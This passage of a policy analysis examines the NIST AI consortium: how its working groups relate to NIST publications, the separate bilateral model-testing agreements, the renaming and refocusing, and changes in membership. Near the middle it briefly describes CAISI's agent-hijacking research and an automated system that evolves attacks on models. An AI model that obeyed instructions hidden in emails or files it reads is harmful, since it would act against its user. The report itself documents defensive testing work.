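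The Public Working Group was separate from the consortium. NIST announced it in June 2023, a month before the seven companies made their commitments and well before the consortium existed. The group used an online workspace to work on governance, the origins of digital content, testing before release, and the disclosure of incidents. NIST therefore got outside help on subjects close to the companies' two promises, but it credits that help to the working group, not the consortium. The consortium also had little chance to contribute, because NIST approved the final text less than six months after the consortium launched.

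The Synthetic Content group's subject matches that of NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4, 2024), a survey of ways to trace, label and detect AI-generated material. NIST thanks "the community" again, along with ten named staff members and guest researchers, and says the report reflects public feedback and consultations with "diverse stakeholders", including people who answered a formal request for information. Those stakeholders could include consortium members, but NIST does not single them out.

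AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is the closest of the four to the red-teaming commitment. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's second draft (2025) is mainly for companies that develop powerful general-purpose models. Its seven objectives include measuring how much a model could help someone cause serious harm, reducing that risk before release, and disclosing how the company manages it. The institute cites the passage of Executive Order 14110 that called for red-teaming guidelines.

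The institute released this draft in January 2025, about a month after the plenary, with long new appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. The consortium's chemical and biological findings could have informed the first of these. But NIST's announcement of the draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, credits more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society who commented on the first version.

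Comments on the second draft of AI 800-1 closed in March 2025, and NIST does not seem to have published a final version. Its March 2026 slides list AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 among its publications on evaluation, but not AI 800-1.

NIST published a draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026. It covers automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft draws on what CAISI learned from evaluating frontier models with "leading U.S. AI organizations", and on measurement research at NIST and elsewhere. Those evaluations sound much more like the bilateral testing than the consortium's work.

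Some consortium members gave NIST their views through the public comment process. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, commented on the draft of AI 600-1. Murray's *Comments on NISTs Draft Profile on Generative AI* notes that the centre belongs to the consortium. The World Privacy Forum, another member, commented on AI 100-4. According to its *WPF advises NIST regarding synthetic content and data governance*, the forum asked NIST to include biometric data in its research on metadata and urged that tools developed under the consortium be reliable and fit for purpose.

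NIST did not assign the plenary presentations to working groups, so the following table matches them by subject.

| Working group | Work presented in December 2024 | NIST document on a similar subject | Contributors NIST acknowledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Management for Generative AI | Voluntary reporting template | AI 600-1 | NIST staff and guest researchers, the Generative AI Public Working Group, public commenters |
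| Synthetic Content | None named | AI 100-4 | NIST staff and guest researchers, "the community", public commenters |
| Capability Evaluations | Findings on chemical and biological misuse | AI 800-2 (draft) | CAISI's AI partners, measurement researchers |
| Red-Teaming | None named | AI 800-1 (draft) | Public commenters |
| Safety and Security | Assessment of safeguards | AI 800-1 (draft) | Public commenters |

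Acknowledgments are an imperfect test of influence. Members may have discussed drafts in working groups, and "the community" could include all of them. But NIST thanked the Public Working Group by name for AI 600-1, so I think its not naming the consortium is some evidence that the consortium had little influence.

The Red-Teaming group has the least visible output. NIST named no guide or method from the group at the plenary, although red-teaming was the subject closest to the companies' first commitment.

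### Testing under separate agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI signed bilateral testing agreements with US AISI in August 2024. These agreements, not the consortium, gave the institute access to both companies' models before and after release.

In October 2024, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) listed the consortium, the agreements with AI companies, and the completed pre-deployment testing of "a new advanced model" as separate achievements. It attributed the testing to the agreements with "two leading AI developers". The achievement it listed for the consortium was its creation, with about 280 members.

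The Commerce Department also reported that developers of the most powerful models had told it about their red-team test results, their plans to train new models, and their large computing clusters. The executive order required these disclosures. A company could therefore have given the government important safety information in 2024 without using either the consortium or a bilateral agreement.

By March 2026 the division was quite explicit. NIST's slides, prepared for an advisory committee, sort CAISI's partnerships by type of agreement and what each type provides:

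| | Memoranda of understanding | Cooperative research and data agreements |
|---|---|---|
| What CAISI gets | Privileged access to models before and after release, and permission to attack them despite the usual terms of service | Private benchmarks, and proprietary data on how AI is spreading |
| What CAISI shares | Evaluation results, in confidence, to improve safeguards and testing methods | Benchmarks that CAISI has improved |
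| Partners | Frontier labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and a US government agency | Specialist testers, universities and others, plus more than 290 organisations through the consortium |

The consortium's role therefore concerns benchmarks and data. A university's benchmark could improve CAISI's tests, which might then reveal a problem in a company's model. But CAISI would have gained access to that model through a separate agreement with the company.

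The slides list three memoranda with frontier labs but do not name the labs. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2024 agreements were both still in force at that point, the third memorandum was with either one of the other five companies (Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta or Microsoft) or a lab outside the seven.

CAISI has also built its own red-teaming tools. One project concerns agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. CAISI built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. In January 2025, when CAISI was still called US AISI, it published early results and released its improved testing code.

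CAISI later developed an automated system that generates attacks, keeps the more successful ones, and varies them to find better ones. The system measures how much effort an attacker needs to break a given model, which is more informative than checking whether the model resists a fixed list of known attacks. NIST credits CAISI with this method, though one might have expected it to come from the consortium's Red-Teaming group.

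### From AI safety to adoption

After the change of administration in January 2025, NIST gradually moved the consortium away from safety. In the March version of the membership agreement, it removed "AI safety" from the skills it expected of members. In June the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the institute's name.

At the consortium's launch in February 2024, the Commerce Department called for "a new measurement science in AI safety". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, directed NIST to convene the consortium to establish a new measurement science that would "promote the development of AI", so safety was no longer the stated purpose.

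NIST reopened the consortium to applicants on 29 May 2026, when it announced the new name. It had expected to do so in 2025. NIST said some earlier work would continue, but the consortium would concentrate on "AI measurement, innovation and adoption". It said the consortium's aims would include promoting American AI technology.

Six task groups replaced the five working groups:

- testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which will draft standards for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use
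- annotation for AI risks and validity, which will support a toolkit for NIST's programme on assessing the risks and impacts of AI
- evaluation and measurement methods, which will look for gaps and open questions in the science of AI evaluation
- bias effects and limitations of generative AI, which will work with IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, on making language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis
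- documentation cards, which will write standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests
- chemical and biological security, which will share new approaches to measurement and evaluation in that field

None of these groups focuses mainly on red-teaming, but the group working with IARPA will study how susceptible models are to attack and whether they leak sensitive information. Safety therefore remains part of the programme under its new name. The chemical and biological group is the most relevant to the risks in the 2023 commitments. NIST said it was "restarting" this group from the consortium's earlier period, so the group's work must have stopped at some point after members presented their findings.

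Two of the groups are taking up work that NIST had already begun elsewhere. In March 2025, NIST started a project to write "zero drafts", early versions of standards to hand to private standards bodies. It chose testing and documentation as the first topics after public input, and asked for comments on an outline of the testing draft by September 2025. It has since issued a fuller draft on documentation, with templates for datasets and models, and says there that the work came from the 2025 project. If either draft becomes a standard, it will be hard to tell how much the consortium's task groups added.

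### Has the work resumed?

NIST's statements about the consortium's activity are a little hard to reconcile. In the formal notice of 29 May 2026, NIST (2026) described its collaborative research as "ongoing". Two months later, NIST told members that it expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026". Some work may have continued at a low level, but the second statement implies that most had lapsed.

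No meeting or publication by the task groups appears to have been reported by late 2026. On 4 August, NIST (2026) opened a draft on evaluation, AI 200-2, for public comment. The invitation went to anyone with an interest, including developers and users of evaluation reports, so it isn't evidence that the groups had started work. A few months is a short time to produce a standard, and members also had new agreements to sign, so it would be unfair to treat the lack of reports as a failure yet.

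FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that it had been "unclear what the organization has been doing" since the consortium was established. According to FedScoop, the consortium's work was difficult to track because NIST had not publicly shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments.

NIST's account is much more positive. In December 2024 NIST wrote that the consortium had been "hard at work" in all five of its areas. In May 2026 NIST credited the consortium with laying a foundation for "global AI metrology", the science of measuring AI, but did not name a measurement method, benchmark or guideline that members had produced.

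FedScoop is mostly right about the consortium's accomplishments, but its claim is slightly too broad, since NIST had published the consortium's research goals, an account of the plenary and the post on tool use. NIST's account of the plenary shows that members did some work, but outsiders would need to see that work to judge its quality.

### Who is still a member?

The seven original signatories to the White House commitments and eight of the nine later ones remain on the member list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026. Stability AI, a provisional member in February 2024, is no longer listed. The list also includes xAI, a frontier developer that did not sign the commitments.

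The list has 190 entries, including one federal agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Duquesne and the State University of New York's campuses at Albany and Buffalo each seem to appear twice under different names. Without those three repeats, the list has about 187 members, over 100 fewer than the total NIST gave in December 2024.

Some well-known inaugural members are missing from the list, including Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Pfizer, Princeton and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. NIST does not explain why the list is shorter. Existing members had to sign an amendment to stay in the renamed consortium, so some may have declined or not finished the paperwork. Others may have left earlier, since the figure of more than 290 in the March 2026 slides could have been out of date.

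NIST also does not indicate on the list which members have signed the amendment, which task groups they have joined, or whether they have contributed anything. Inflection, OpenAI and the New York Public Library each have a one-line entry.
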